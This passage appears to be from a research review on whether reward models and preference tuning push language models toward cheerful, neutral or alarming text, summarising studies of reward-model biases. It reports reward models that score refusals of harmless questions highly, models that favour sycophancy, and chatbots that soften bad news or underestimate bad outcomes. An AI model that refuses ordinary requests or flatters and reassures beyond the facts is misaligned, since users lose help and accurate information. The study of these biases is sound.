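This test can't show whether the reward model responds to arousal, because Mistral 7B had to keep the intensity of each sentence. The researchers also didn't choose at random which answers would become more cheerful. An answer that Mistral 7B made more cheerful may have changed in other ways that the labels don't capture.

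### Every one-word answer

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) tested ten newer reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Each model scored every token in its vocabulary as a reply to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A token is a word or a fragment of text, and these vocabularies contain about 128,000 or 256,000 of them. Scoring every token prevented the researchers from biasing the result by choosing convenient examples.

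One reward model gave its highest scores to words such as "love", "felicity", "wonder" and "hope", and its lowest to slurs and words for violence. Another model from the same developer scored "freedom" highest and gave its lowest scores mostly to fragments of computer code, but also to words for gay people. A low score therefore does not always reflect negative sentiment. Christian and colleagues suggest that the names of minority groups score low because they often appear in rejected or unsafe training examples.

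To measure the role of sentiment, the researchers matched the tokens to two published word lists, one that marks words as positive or negative and one that rates them from −5 to +5. They then repeated the analysis with "best" and "worst" in place of "greatest". For each question, they fitted one line to the positive words and another to the negative words. A steep line for the positive words means the score rises a lot from mildly positive words to very positive ones.

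| Question | Words with higher scores | Words with the steeper slope | Models with that difference in slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest thing ever | Positive | Positive | 8 of 10 |
| Best thing ever | Positive | Positive | 9 of 10 |
| Worst thing ever | Negative | Negative | 5 of 10 |

The reversal in the last row is the most informative result for premise 4. A reward model with a strong fixed preference for negative words would score "murder" above "love" even as the greatest thing ever, and one with an equally strong preference for positive words would score "love" above "murder" even as the worst. On average these models did neither, so they were mainly rewarding words that fit the question.

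A smaller fixed liking could still exist alongside this reward for fit. Suppose that the score depends on a word's valence v in two ways:

score = F · q · v + L · v

Here q is +1 when the question asks for the best thing and −1 when it asks for the worst. F is the reward for fitting the question, and L is a preference for positive words regardless of the question. The slope is L + F under "best" and L − F under "worst". If the slopes were +1.0 and −0.6, for example, F would be 0.8 and L would be 0.2. The slope changes sign between the two questions if F is larger than L, so a reversal rules out a preference for positive words larger than F but not a smaller one. This simple version ignores that the slopes in the study differ between positive and negative words.

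### The best answers to "worst"

Some further evidence suggests that reward models give slightly higher scores to positive text. Christian and colleagues used a search algorithm that swaps one token at a time to find short strings with extremely high or low scores. They ran it only on the smallest of the ten reward models. These are the results for strings of three tokens.

| Question | Highest score found | Lowest score found | Gap |
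|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest thing ever | 9.4 | −12.6 | 22.0 |
| Best thing ever | 8.3 | −12.4 | 20.7 |
| Worst thing ever | 4.6 | −12.5 | 17.1 |

The highest-scoring answer to the "worst" question, a string containing the word "regret", scored well below the highest-scoring answers to the other questions. The lowest scores were almost the same for all three questions, so the gap between the best and worst answers is smaller when the right answer is something bad. This gap is more informative than the top score alone, because adding a constant to every score for one prompt would change the top score but not the gap, and would have no effect on training.

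The searches for longer answers had a similar result. For the prompt "What is the worst thing ever?", the highest-scoring strings included claims that the matter is debatable or can't be measured. One search started from such a claim, but another started from a row of x's and reached much the same message. Answers that stressed subjectivity also scored well for the "best" version of the question, though less distinctively. Christian and colleagues suggest that the model may avoid negative sentiment even where it would be appropriate.

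If larger reward models behave in the same way, they would penalise some answers that are rightly alarming. For example, when a user asks for the worst likely outcome of a medical test, a policy tuned on such scores might learn to reply that outcomes vary instead of naming the worst one. The evidence is weak, because it comes from a few searches on one small model, and the search algorithm may have missed better answers. The strings it found are also barely grammatical, so a real policy would seldom produce them.

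### Telling bad things apart

A reward model can also make errors in scoring negative content without favoring it. Christian and colleagues compared the ten models with EloEverything, a website where people see two things, such as sliced bread and bike lanes, and pick the one they rank higher. More than 12,000 users had made about 1.8 million comparisons of over 7,000 items. The researchers had each model score the same items as answers to a question about the greatest thing, person or concept ever.

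Kendall's τ measures agreement between two rankings as the share of item pairs they put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average τ between people and models was 0.29 over all items, 0.19 among the 100 items that people ranked highest, and 0.08 among the 100 they ranked lowest. Ignoring ties, the models put two of the top items in the same order as people about 60% of the time. For two of the bottom items, the figure was about 54%, little better than the 50% expected from guessing. People ranked the Holocaust last, but most of the models placed it substantially higher.

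Suppose a reward model gives a spilled coffee, a burglary and a massacre a score of about −9 each, and gives love a score of 4. Its scores don't separate a nuisance from an atrocity, but all three are below love. A model that preferred bad things would score them above love. The two faults would also affect tuning differently. If two bad answers have the same score, tuning leaves the odds between them as they were in the reference model, so the worse answer becomes neither more nor less likely relative to the other.

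Christian and colleagues think this weakness may come partly from the usual practice of asking annotators which answer is better. By the same reasoning as in Shafir's custody experiment, that question could make reward models more sensitive to differences among good answers than among bad ones.

Part of the low agreement may come from the human rankings. Items had 479 comparisons on average, but some had only six, and noisy ranks limit the agreement any model could achieve. The reward models were also scoring answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, for which the order of the worst answers hardly matters. A fairer test of how well they distinguish among bad things would use a question about the worst thing ever.

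At the top of the list, the models showed a stronger preference for pleasant feelings than people did. The website's users ranked the universe first and gravity seventh, while the models placed both around 320th on average. Five of the ten models ranked "Unconditional love" first. The comparison is rough because the users see pictures as well as words and don't represent the general population, but the difference favours the rival hypothesis that training rewards pleasant text.

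Testing one-word answers leaves most of the question about negative and dramatic content unanswered. The word "cancer" has a valence, but a writer can't use it alone to break the news gently or cruelly, exaggerate a risk, or set two parties against each other. Researchers could extend the method to arousal, because surveys have rated many single words for it, but this study used only sentiment lists. Reward models also train mainly on full answers, so their scores for isolated tokens may not predict their scores for paragraphs.

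### Flipping the sentiment of whole texts

In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of sentiment in longer texts. They had GPT-4o rewrite film reviews to reverse the sentiment and change nothing else, then scored the results with several leading reward models. They compared each rewrite with a second one that restored the original sentiment, which cancels the effect of any tidying by GPT-4o. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* later made the same kind of comparison.

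The researchers showed why this matters by estimating an effect that should be about zero, that of beginning a review with a vowel. They first added spelling mistakes to the reviews that began with a vowel. In one example, the misspelt original scored −7.6. A rewrite that began with a consonant scored −5.6, as did a second rewrite that began with a vowel again. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would have suggested a two-point penalty for beginning with a vowel, but the whole difference came from the spelling mistakes.

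The method found larger effects for sentiment than a plain comparison of positive and negative reviews did, so the reward models' response to sentiment is not just a by-product of other differences between those reviews. For length, complexity and helpfulness, plain comparisons overstated the effects.

The unwanted changes cancel out only if they don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. This is reasonable to assume for spelling but doubtful for emotion. If GPT-4o used stronger language when it made a review hostile than when it made one friendly, part of the measured effect would come from the stronger language.

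Reversing the sentiment of a review also reverses its verdict, as in one example that changed "the worst movie" to "the best movie". A prompt that asks for a film review leaves the verdict open, so both versions can be good answers. Most questions to a chatbot don't leave the answer open in this way. Changing "the tumour is malignant" to "the tumour is harmless" makes a correct answer false, and that should affect a reward model's score more than tone does. A test of tone would need to keep the diagnosis the same and vary only how the answer delivers it.

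### Features inside reward models

Another approach is to examine what happens inside the reward model. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built a reward model that first converts an answer into features with a sparse autoencoder, like the ones Movva and colleagues trained on preference data. The score is then a weighted sum:

score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …

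Here, z is how strongly a feature is active. Training on preference pairs sets the weights w, and GPT-4o describes what each feature responds to.

This design is appealing because it makes every contribution to the score visible. If one feature were active only for alarming text, the sign of its weight would show whether alarm raises or lowers the score. Developers could also change only that weight, as Zhang and colleagues did with features related to safety. Among their examples of rewarded features, one concerns calculations and programming and another concerns ethical matters such as privacy and respect, but neither is about emotion.

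The autoencoder may spread alarm over many features or mix it with something else, such as medical vocabulary. Researchers also have to search the features for it. *SAFER* (2025) describes a procedure that rates a reward model's features for relevance to safety and keeps only those with the top rating. Researchers could rate the same features for gloom, alarm or conflict.

Oprea and Bâra instead estimated how much individual words contributed to a reward model's scores for the replies to the user who felt better when drunk. In the reply annotators chose, "mindfulness" contributed +0.29, "breaths" +0.20 and "stressed" +0.17. In the rejected reply, "glad" contributed +0.09 and "enjoying" −0.03. The unpleasant word "stressed" contributed more than either cheerful word, presumably because it was part of useful advice. The word "alcohol" contributed +0.72 in the chosen reply and +0.14 in the rejected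 one.

These figures suggest that the score depended on how a reply used a word, and not simply on whether the word was positive or negative. But a single conversation can't establish a general pattern, and such estimates split credit among words that have meaning only together. In a broader test from the same work, the researchers gave their best reward model an automatic toxicity score along with the text, and its accuracy in predicting annotators' choices rose from 72% to 78%. That was more than it gained from information about length, refusals or similarity to the prompt. Since annotators rejected toxic answers slightly more often, a model that uses this information would tend to give hostile text lower scores.

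### Later tests of full answers

More recent work on full answers has mostly looked for other biases. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) measured five strong reward models and found problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence, as well as biases related to the order of answers and the styles of particular language models. *BiasReducer* (2026) lists length, verbosity, confidence, hedging and sycophancy among the attributes it tests.

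A reward model that overvalues confidence might favour "This will destroy your liver" over "this can damage the liver in some people" because the more alarming sentence is also more confident. It would equally favour "this is completely safe" over an accurate statement of a small risk. A bias towards confidence could therefore increase unwarranted alarm in some answers and unwarranted reassurance in others, without any preference for negative or positive text.

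Automated searches might find a preference for drama that nobody had thought to test. *RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a system that generated explanations for a reward model's scores on 50 pairs of answers, then tested those explanations on counterfactual versions of the answers. It found six possible biases, including preferences for redundant elaboration, polished language and uncertainty expressed in numbers. However, a sample of 50 pairs is too small to reliably include rare differences. If one pair in a hundred differed in how alarming its answers were, a random sample of 50 would contain no such pair about 60% of the time.

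*DynaCF* (2026) comes closer to testing tone. Its method rewrites the chosen answer to neutralise surface features such as tone, formatting and verbosity, and keeps the rejected answer as it was. It then measures how far the gap between their scores moves:

change = |gap before − gap after|

The absolute value removes the sign, so a large change could mean that the emotional wording had either raised or lowered the score. The sign may not matter for reducing a model's sensitivity to style. But to find out whether reward models favour drama, researchers would need to keep the sign and neutralise tone separately from formatting and length.

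*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* provides the most useful comparison because it tests reward models and people on the same counterfactual pairs. For jargon, the skew was 47.5% among reward models and 20.9% among people. The tests cover features such as length, jargon and vagueness, but the procedure would work just as well for a calm and an alarming version of a medical answer that give the same facts.

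The closest thing to a result on arousal is about exclamation marks. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists them as a known bias because reward models can prefer answers that contain them. Exclamation marks usually signal intensity, so this could be a small preference for arousal, but the paper's example is "Sure!", which is eager and friendly. A reward model could prefer that opening and still give a low score to an alarming answer such as "Don't wait! This could be the first sign of something deadly!"

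## Whether a skew comes from the annotators or from elsewhere

Reward models usually score positive text above negative text, and annotators in most of the public datasets also favored positive text. This agreement isn't enough to show that a reward model learns its skew from the labels, which is the second half of premise 4. In the SEAL measurements, most of the effect of sentiment was present before the reward model was trained on any HH-RLHF labels.

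### Inheritance as a causal claim

A reward model inherits a preference from its annotators if changing their judgments, and nothing else, would change the preference. Let S be the skew, meaning the average score of cheerful versions of answers minus the average score of neutral versions with the same content. It depends on the base model B, the prompts and answers D, and the labels L:

inherited skew = S(B, D, L) − S(B, D, L′)

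L′ is the set of labels that the same annotators would have given if tone had not affected their judgment. Researchers could approximate L′ by showing annotators the same answers rewritten in a neutral tone, then attaching their choices to the original answers. If S is 0.5 points with the real labels and 0.4 with L′, the annotators' reaction to cheerfulness accounts for 0.1 points, and the other 0.4 would have appeared without it.

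Shuffling all the labels at random would be easier, but it would also destroy the information about which answers are accurate. If the skew then vanished, it must have depended on the labels, but perhaps only because accurate answers in the dataset happened to be cheerful.

Several other sources could produce the same skew, and each calls for its own experiment.

| Source | How it could favour cheerful text | What to vary while the rest stays fixed |
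|---|---|---|
| Base model | Pretraining text associates cheerful words with good answers | The base model |
| Answers offered for comparison | No pair contains a grim answer that is also good | The models or instructions that produce the answers |
| Written guidelines | Rules about harm lead annotators to reject grim answers | The guidelines |
| Accidental correlation with quality | Accurate answers happen to be more cheerful | The tone of the answers |

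A skew caused by annotation guidelines is hard to classify because the guidelines affect the reward model through the annotators. If the developer tells annotators to reject grim answers, the reward model learns from their judgments, but those judgments reflect the developer's policy more than the annotators' own taste.

### Changing the labels

An early experiment on formatting showed that a few examples can skew a reward model. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) started with UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers judged by GPT-4, and removed every example containing bold text or lists. They then added a few pairs of answers that differed only in formatting, with the formatted answer marked as preferred. The table shows how often the resulting reward models preferred the formatted version of an answer.

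| Added pairs, as a share of the dataset | Preference for lists | Preference for bold text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0% | 57.5% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% | 61.0% |
| 0.35% | 74.0% | 66.0% |
| 0.70% | 77.5% | 88.0% |
| 1.40% | 79.5% | Not reported |

The dataset had at most 71,600 pairs, so 0.7% is no more than about 500 pairs. But lists are easy to recognise, and every added label favoured the same kind of answer. If annotators had instead preferred the dramatic answer in 60% of 500 pairs, it would have led by only 100 votes, and drama takes many more forms than a list does. The experiment is good evidence that reward models quickly learn a consistent preference, but not that they would learn a mild and inconsistent one as easily.

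The reward model preferred bold text in 57.5% of pairs, even though its training data contained none. With 200 pairs, that result is only just outside the range expected by chance. If the preference is real, it may come from the base model, which uses a lot of bold text in its own answers. But the base model also writes many lists, and the reward model had no preference for those, so a base model's writing habits don't always become preferences.

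Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, came closer to the causal definition by changing the labels while keeping the answers the same. In their task, a language model recommends one of two jobs, one held mostly by women and the other mostly by men, to a person whose name and pronouns indicate a gender. Whenever a label favoured the recommendation that went against the stereotype, the researchers reversed the label with probability q. They then trained reward models on the altered labels and used these models to select answers for fine-tuning.

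As q rose, models tuned with conventional neural reward models made many more stereotyped recommendations. The bias also spread to film recommendations, although the altered labels concerned only jobs. If a preference for drama spread the same way, annotators' taste for dramatic political answers could affect the scores of medical answers.

Injecting a bias into labels shows that labels can cause a skew, but not that annotators' real labels do. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used real differences between people. In the study, 1,095 participants in the United States and Germany rated answers from a single pool of 1,761 prompt–answer pairs about gender, and the researchers tuned separate models on equal numbers of ratings from different groups.

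The model tuned on liberals' ratings scored 5.0 percentage points better on emotional awareness than the one tuned on conservatives' ratings. On the same measure, models tuned on White and Black participants' ratings differed by 4.7 points. Models tuned on women's and men's ratings differed by 3.4 points on toxicity. So it seems to matter who does the labelling, even when the answers come from the same pool. But each participant rated only five pairs, so the groups didn't judge identical samples. The researchers also used direct preference optimization, so the results concern tuned models, not the scores of a separate reward model.

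### What the base model contributes

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined the effect of the base model. They extended the earlier one-word tests to 54 prompts, half about the best thing and half about the worst, and ran them on ten leading reward models. Six were built on Meta's Llama language models and four on Google's Gemma models.

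The researchers used a published dictionary of agency words, which concern individual goals (such as "freedom" and "success"), and communion words, which concern relationships (such as "love" and "family"). For the question about the best thing, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than Gemma-based ones did. For the question about the worst thing, the pattern reversed. The differences were medium-sized, about 0.4 standard deviations.

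The preference is relative, since the Llama-based models also gave high scores to communion words. On average, the ten highest-scoring words for a Gemma-based model included five communion words and no agency words, while those for a Llama-based model included 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

Different developers had trained these reward models, often on different data, so differences in training could also have explained the pattern. Christian and colleagues therefore looked at Llama and Gemma before any reward-model training. The probabilities the language models gave to the same words had the same pattern, in both the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions.

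They also measured the difference between two language models as if it were a reward. Rearranging the formula for ideal tuning gives the reward that would turn a model π₁ into another model π₂:

r(x, y) = β · log(π₂(y|x) / π₁(y|x)) + a constant for each prompt

The raw ratio is misleading for words that neither model is likely to write. If a word's probability rises from one in a trillion to one in a billion, the logarithm of the ratio is about 6.9. If it rises from 10% to 60%, the logarithm is only about 1.8, even though this change affects the model's answers far more. The researchers therefore multiplied the logarithm by the average of the two probabilities, which reduces the first value almost to zero and the second to about 0.63.

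They used this measure and the prompt about the greatest thing ever to compare Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models in 21 pairings. In every pairing, "freedom" was more characteristic of the Llama model and "love" of the Gemma model. The gap generally grew with model size.

The most direct evidence comes from reward models that the researchers trained themselves. They started from a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and a Gemma model with 2 billion, and used the same preference data and training settings for both. With about 77,000 preference pairs from the Skywork dataset, the gap between the two was widest early in training, narrowed until about a third of the way through, and then levelled off without closing.

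They used a second dataset to vary the amount of data from 13,000 to 106,000 pairs. It took roughly 100,000 pairs to reduce the difference between the Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models, and the choice of dataset mattered little. A reward model based on Alibaba's Qwen favoured communion even more than the Gemma-based one, and 100,000 pairs did not close its gap with either of the others.

Some existing Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models still differed strikingly after training on more than 630,000 pairs. But their developers used a method that preserves the base model's ability to generate text, and the method may also preserve the base model's biases. The comparison therefore can't establish how much ordinary preference data would be enough to remove such differences.

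Training on the labels did change the models' scores. The Gemma-based model's scores rose for words such as "choice" and fell for "neighbors" and "volunteers". The Llama-based model's scores rose for "families" and "marriages" and fell for "accuracy". The same labels brought the two models closer together, but their starting points still influenced their final scores.

These results concern tone only indirectly, since "love" and "freedom" are both pleasant. Comparing base models also reveals only the biases on which they differ. Dodds and colleagues found that human writing contains more positive words than negative ones, so every base model may learn a similar bias toward cheerful text. Replacing Llama with Gemma would then leave the skew unchanged, and a researcher might wrongly attribute it to the labels. Training a model on L′ would reveal the mistake, because the skew would remain.

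Base models also affect scores for full answers. *RewardBench 2* (2025), which introduced the safety test that Movva and colleagues used, reports that reward models rank answers from their own base model slightly higher than other reward models do. The effect remains when the paper separates reward models by training data. A reward model built on a base model that writes dramatically might therefore score dramatic answers slightly higher, whatever its annotators preferred.

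Fein and colleagues compared reward models trained in the same way from different base models. They selected questions that each reward model could answer correctly, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The 8-billion-parameter model based on Qwen favoured the wrong suggestion in about 24% of cases, and the Llama-based model of the same size did so in about 31%. The base model therefore affected the strength of the bias, but may not have been its origin, since both models had it.

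### Rules about harm

Annotation guidelines can create a skew that looks like the annotators' own taste. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) describes a harmlessness reward model for HH-RLHF that gives high scores to refusals of harmless questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. A second reward model, which the researchers kept out of training, gives the same refusals low scores.

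Annotators choosing the less harmful of two answers will often pick a refusal, and a reward model can learn from many such choices that refusing is good in general. It could then score a refusal above information about yogurt even if the annotators did not dislike that information. In the same way, a rule against distressing content could teach a model to penalise a calm mention of death in an answer about planning a funeral.

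HH-RLHF's crowdworkers' preference for a neutral tone may thus come partly from the emphasis on harmlessness. To test this, researchers would need to have similar groups of annotators judge the same pairs under different rules.

Written rules don't fully determine the labels, though. Gaebler and colleagues had three language models rank answers according to the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models, which discourages sycophancy. They estimated how much weight each model's rankings gave to various criteria. Gemma's rankings rewarded sycophancy, Qwen's gave it almost no weight, and those of GPT-OSS, an OpenAI model, penalized it. All three models had the same rules, and no person ranked the answers, so the reward for sycophancy in Gemma's rankings must have come from the model or the way it applied the rules.

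### Features that accompany good answers

A skew can depend on the labels even if annotators have no preference for the feature itself. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* provides the best evidence of this because it compares training data, reward models and people's reactions to isolated features. The features are length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. The researchers used counterfactual pairs to test four reward models, all trained on Skywork data. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature.

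Jargon is the clearest case. When only one answer in a training pair contained jargon, annotators chose it 54.4% of the time. On the counterfactual pairs, people chose the answer with jargon 20.9% of the time and the reward models chose it 47.5% of the time. Annotators probably chose jargon more often in the training data because it often came with expertise, which they valued. The reward models' rate is much closer to the rate in the training data than to people's reaction to the jargon itself. Different people judged the two sets, so differences in taste could explain part of the gap between 54.4% and 20.9%.

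Across the five features, the average correlation was +0.36 with a strong reward model's preferences and −0.12 with human preferences. The reward model therefore tended to favour features that people, on average, slightly disliked. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* also reports that the reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases.

Some of that conflict is probably noise in the human verdicts. The paper's measure of agreement counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two-thirds. Three people choosing at random between two answers would average 75% on this measure, and the annotators scored 74% for sycophancy and 72% for length. Even a perfect model of human preferences would often disagree with such majorities. Agreement was higher for structure (81%) and vagueness (86%), but the paper's authors judged vagueness themselves.

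The overall rates are more reliable than the verdicts on individual pairs. For length, the reward models preferred the longer version 60% of the time and people 34%. Random voting would pull the human figure towards 50%, so it can't explain a figure that low. For sycophancy, the reward models favoured the flattering version slightly less often than people did. The paper shows that a reward model can acquire a preference its annotators don't share, but it did not test valence or drama, so it can't establish where a preference for positive text comes from.

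The same work offers a remedy, counterfactual data augmentation. The researchers took training pairs in which neither answer had the unwanted feature and asked GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer. They then trained the reward models further to prefer the original chosen answer to the altered one. With 500 to 1,000 training examples per feature, the models' average rate of conflict with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The average gap between the models' skew and people's skew fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points, and scores on a general test of reward models hardly changed.

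The method worked best for the features where the reward models' preference most exceeded people's. The models' rate of disagreement with people fell by about 23 percentage points for vagueness and 17 for jargon. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. Both increases are within the margin of error, but the researchers attribute them to overcorrection, because the models had not preferred these features more than people did.

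Using this remedy against drama without first measuring the skew would carry the same risk. If a reward model already scores alarming answers too low, adding alarm to hundreds of rejected answers would lower those scores further, including for answers whose alarm is warranted.

### Preferences that reward models fail to learn

Annotators can also have a preference that the reward model lacks. MultiPref's annotators tended to choose wordier answers, and older reward models commonly favour length too. But Fein and colleagues found that several newer ones penalise verbosity in answers to school mathematics problems, sometimes so strongly that they prefer a concise wrong answer to a long correct one. Developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length and seem to have overcorrected. Reber and colleagues found signs that a reward model designed to correct several biases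 may similarly have started to penalise complexity.

A reward model's structure can also limit how much bias it learns from its labels. In the job experiment, Gaebler and colleagues trained a second kind of reward model, which scores answers on a fixed list of criteria and adds up the weighted scores. One criterion measured whether the recommendation changed with the person's gender, but not which gender benefited. The model therefore had little way to learn a stereotype from the altered labels, and the share of stereotyped recommendations barely changed as the researchers added more bias to them.

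A reward model's preference for positive text, or its lack of preference for negative text, is therefore weak evidence about what its annotators prefer. Annotators could slightly prefer alarming answers while the base model's bias toward positive text, rules about harm or the developer's corrections outweighed that preference. Premise 3 would then be true and premise 4 false. The experiments that changed labels covered formatting, refusals and gender stereotypes, so the share of any tonal skew that comes from annotators remains unmeasured.

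## Emotional tone in models tuned with human feedback

Premise 5 is that tuning against a reward model makes a policy write more negative or dramatic text. It doesn't matter here whether the reward model's preferences came from annotators, the base model or written guidelines, because tuning responds only to the scores. Mathematically, tuning can almost certainly turn a slight preference into a strong tendency. It is harder to establish which tendencies tuning produces in practice, because most research on chatbot tone compares finished models with human writers, not the same model before and after tuning. Models tuned to win audiences learn from a different signal and may behave differently.

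### From a slight preference to a habit

Suppose that a reward model scores alarming answers 0.2 points higher than calm answers that are equally good in other ways. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, people would prefer the alarming answer 55% of the time, which is not far from a coin toss. Suppose also that the reference model gives alarming answers to 20% of some group of prompts, or odds of 1 to 4. With a penalty strength β of 0.1, ideal tuning multiplies those odds by

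exp(0.2 / 0.1) = e² ≈ 7.4

If the reward model scores alarming answers 0.2 points higher than calm ones, tuning multiplies the odds of an alarming answer by 7.4, and alarming answers rise from 20% to about 65% of outputs. If it scores calm answers 0.2 points higher instead, alarming answers fall to about 3%. Both results depend heavily on β.

| β | Alarming answers if the reward favours alarm | Alarming answers if the reward favours calm |
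|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 17% |
| 0.2 | 40% | 8% |
| 0.1 | 65% | 3% |
| 0.05 | 93% | 0.5% |

At β = 0.1, the policy stops at 65% because beyond that point the penalty would grow faster than the reward. Moving from 20% to 65% raises the average reward by about 0.09 and adds a penalty of about 0.05. Answering every prompt with alarm would raise the reward by 0.16 but add a penalty of about 0.16, leaving no net gain over the policy before tuning.

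In real training, accuracy and relevance also affect scores, so if alarming answers tend to be less accurate, their average advantage may disappear. Developers also usually stop before the policy reaches the ideal solution that the formula describes. In the SEAL measurements, a one-step rise in sentiment corresponded to a score 0.77 points higher, which at β = 0.1 would multiply the odds by about 2,200. That prediction is so extreme that the formula seems a poor guide to the size of the change, though it is a better guide to the direction. It also implies that a preference too weak to detect in a dataset could still be obvious in a tuned model.

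### Summaries before and after tuning

The most direct evidence on sentiment comes from *Why Summaries Turn Neutral* (Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues, 2026), which compares summaries written before and after preference tuning. The researchers first trained two open language models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, on example summaries, a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They then tuned the models against a reward model with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm for RLHF, at three penalty strengths. They trained further copies with direct preference optimization (DPO).

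The researchers used Reddit posts and news stories from CNN and the Daily Mail, keeping only those with a clearly positive or negative tone. They scored the summaries with a fixed sentiment classifier. Their main measure is sentiment variance, or how widely the scores spread across the summaries. The last column of the table is calculated from their results.

| Training | β | Sentiment variance | Change from SFT |
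|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | – | 0.210 | – |
| PPO | 0.05 | 0.184 | −12% |
| PPO | 0.10 | 0.121 | −42% |
| PPO | 0.20 | 0.073 | −65% |
| DPO | 0.1 | 0.168 | −20% |
| DPO | 0.2 | 0.152 | −28% |
| DPO | 0.5 | 0.141 | −33% |

The paper's abstract gives the reduction in variance under RLHF as 30–40%. The three PPO results average 40%, but none of them falls in that range. The paper gives 25–30% for DPO, which fits the average of 27% but only one of the three settings. After tuning, the summaries overlapped slightly more with human-written ones, so variance fell without an obvious loss of content.

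A fall in the variance of sentiment scores doesn't show whether summaries became more positive or more negative. If half the summaries score −0.5 and half score +0.5, the variance is 0.25. It drops to zero if they all move to the same score, whether that is −0.5, 0 or +0.5. The paper doesn't report average sentiment before and after tuning, so its variance figures alone would fit summaries that had become uniformly neutral, cheerful or bleak.

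The human evaluation is more informative. Three annotators rated 50 pairs of summaries and found the RLHF summaries more neutral, with an average of 2.1 against 3.4 for the SFT summaries. Their agreement was reasonably good (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The sample is small and the paper gives no margin of error. Still, the result is what the rival hypothesis predicts if annotators reward neutral text. The same shift toward neutral language could make a summary of a report about a real danger less alarming than it should be.

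### A penalty that works backwards

Oddly, the strongest KL penalty in the table goes with the largest loss of variance. A stronger penalty should keep the summaries closer to their original tone, and if β were large enough, the policy would hardly change and the variance would stay near 0.210. The DPO results, where β plays the same role, show the same pattern.

Krasitskii and colleagues think the penalty itself suppresses rare and emotional words. In theory, though, it should counteract the loss of such words, because it compares the policy with a reference model that already used them. Once the policy uses "heartbreaking" less often than the reference model does, log(π/π_ref) for that word is negative, and the penalty becomes a bonus for using it.

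They support their explanation with a method that divides the influence on each emotional word among the reward, the penalty and PPO's clipping rule, which limits the size of each update. According to the paper, the penalty accounts for about 82% of the negative influence, but in the table behind that figure, the positive and negative shares for each component add up to 100%. The 82% is therefore the share of the penalty's own influence that was negative. The corresponding shares are 75% for clipping and 58% for the reward model. These figures don't show which component did most to remove emotion.

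This pattern could in principle arise if most emotional summaries scored slightly below neutral ones but a few scored far above them. A fairly strong penalty would then favour neutral summaries, while a weak one would let the few exceptions dominate and bring the variance back up. The paper offers no evidence of such scores. An error in the training code or in the labelling of β would be a simpler explanation, and repeating the experiment with much stronger penalties would help to show which is right.

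Other results in the paper also make its numbers hard to interpret. Krasitskii and colleagues write that tuning suppresses sentiment more in Finnish and Hungarian than in languages with simpler word forms. But the variance after tuning was higher in Finnish (0.163) and Hungarian (0.175) than in English (0.121), and the paper doesn't give each language's variance before tuning. They also write that summaries lose more sentiment when the model uses its own words than when it copies sentences from the source, but the reported variance is higher for summaries in the model's own words (0.208 compared with 0.142).

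Both statements would make sense if a higher number meant more drift from the source's sentiment. That reading would also explain the puzzling β results, since stronger penalties would then go with less drift. But it would mean that the model before RLHF, at 0.210, drifted the most, which contradicts the main finding. The human ratings don't depend on this measure, which is another reason to give them more weight.

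The proposed fix relaxes the training penalty for emotional words, multiplying it by 1 − γ wherever a word list or classifier identifies one. The variance rose from 0.121 to 0.158 with γ = 0.3 and to 0.167 with γ = 0.5. The distribution of sentiment in the summaries also moved closer to that of the source texts, and overlap with human-written summaries fell by no more than half a point. Annotators gave the modified model's summaries an average of 2.9, between the other two averages.

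The paper reports that the fix reduces drift by 18% and 22%, which is close to the recovered variance as a share of the original 0.210. As a share of the variance that RLHF removed, the recovery is larger, at 42% and 52%. A more basic problem is that the fix should not work if the reward model gives emotional words lower scores, because a weaker penalty would then let the policy drop more of them. Its apparent success depends on the same unexplained pattern as the results for β, so developers would need to see it replicated before relying on it.

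### Softened news and optimistic forecasts

Reports of similar softening in chatbots are common, but few compare the model with an earlier version. *ChatGPT Reads Your Tone and Responds Accordingly* (2025) describes GPT-4 (2023) as softening bad news and tempering a user's negative tone. On sensitive subjects such as justice and drugs, its answers stayed neutral whatever the user's tone, which is evidence against a simple bias towards matching the user's mood. The paper links the softening to RLHF, but it reports GPT-4's behaviour only after tuning.

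A model could also underestimate how likely bad outcomes are. Sicilia, Kim and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Deal, or no deal (or who knows)?* with eight collections of real conversations, including disputes between Wikipedia editors, bargaining over goods and appeals for charity. Language models read the beginning of a conversation and estimated the probability of some outcome. For outcomes such as a personal attack, an unhappy negotiator or a refusal to donate, GPT-4's estimates were about 11 percentage points too low on average, and Llama-2-chat 70B's were about 6 points too low. Across all outcomes, both models' estimates were only about 1 point too low, so the models weren't giving low estimates for everything.

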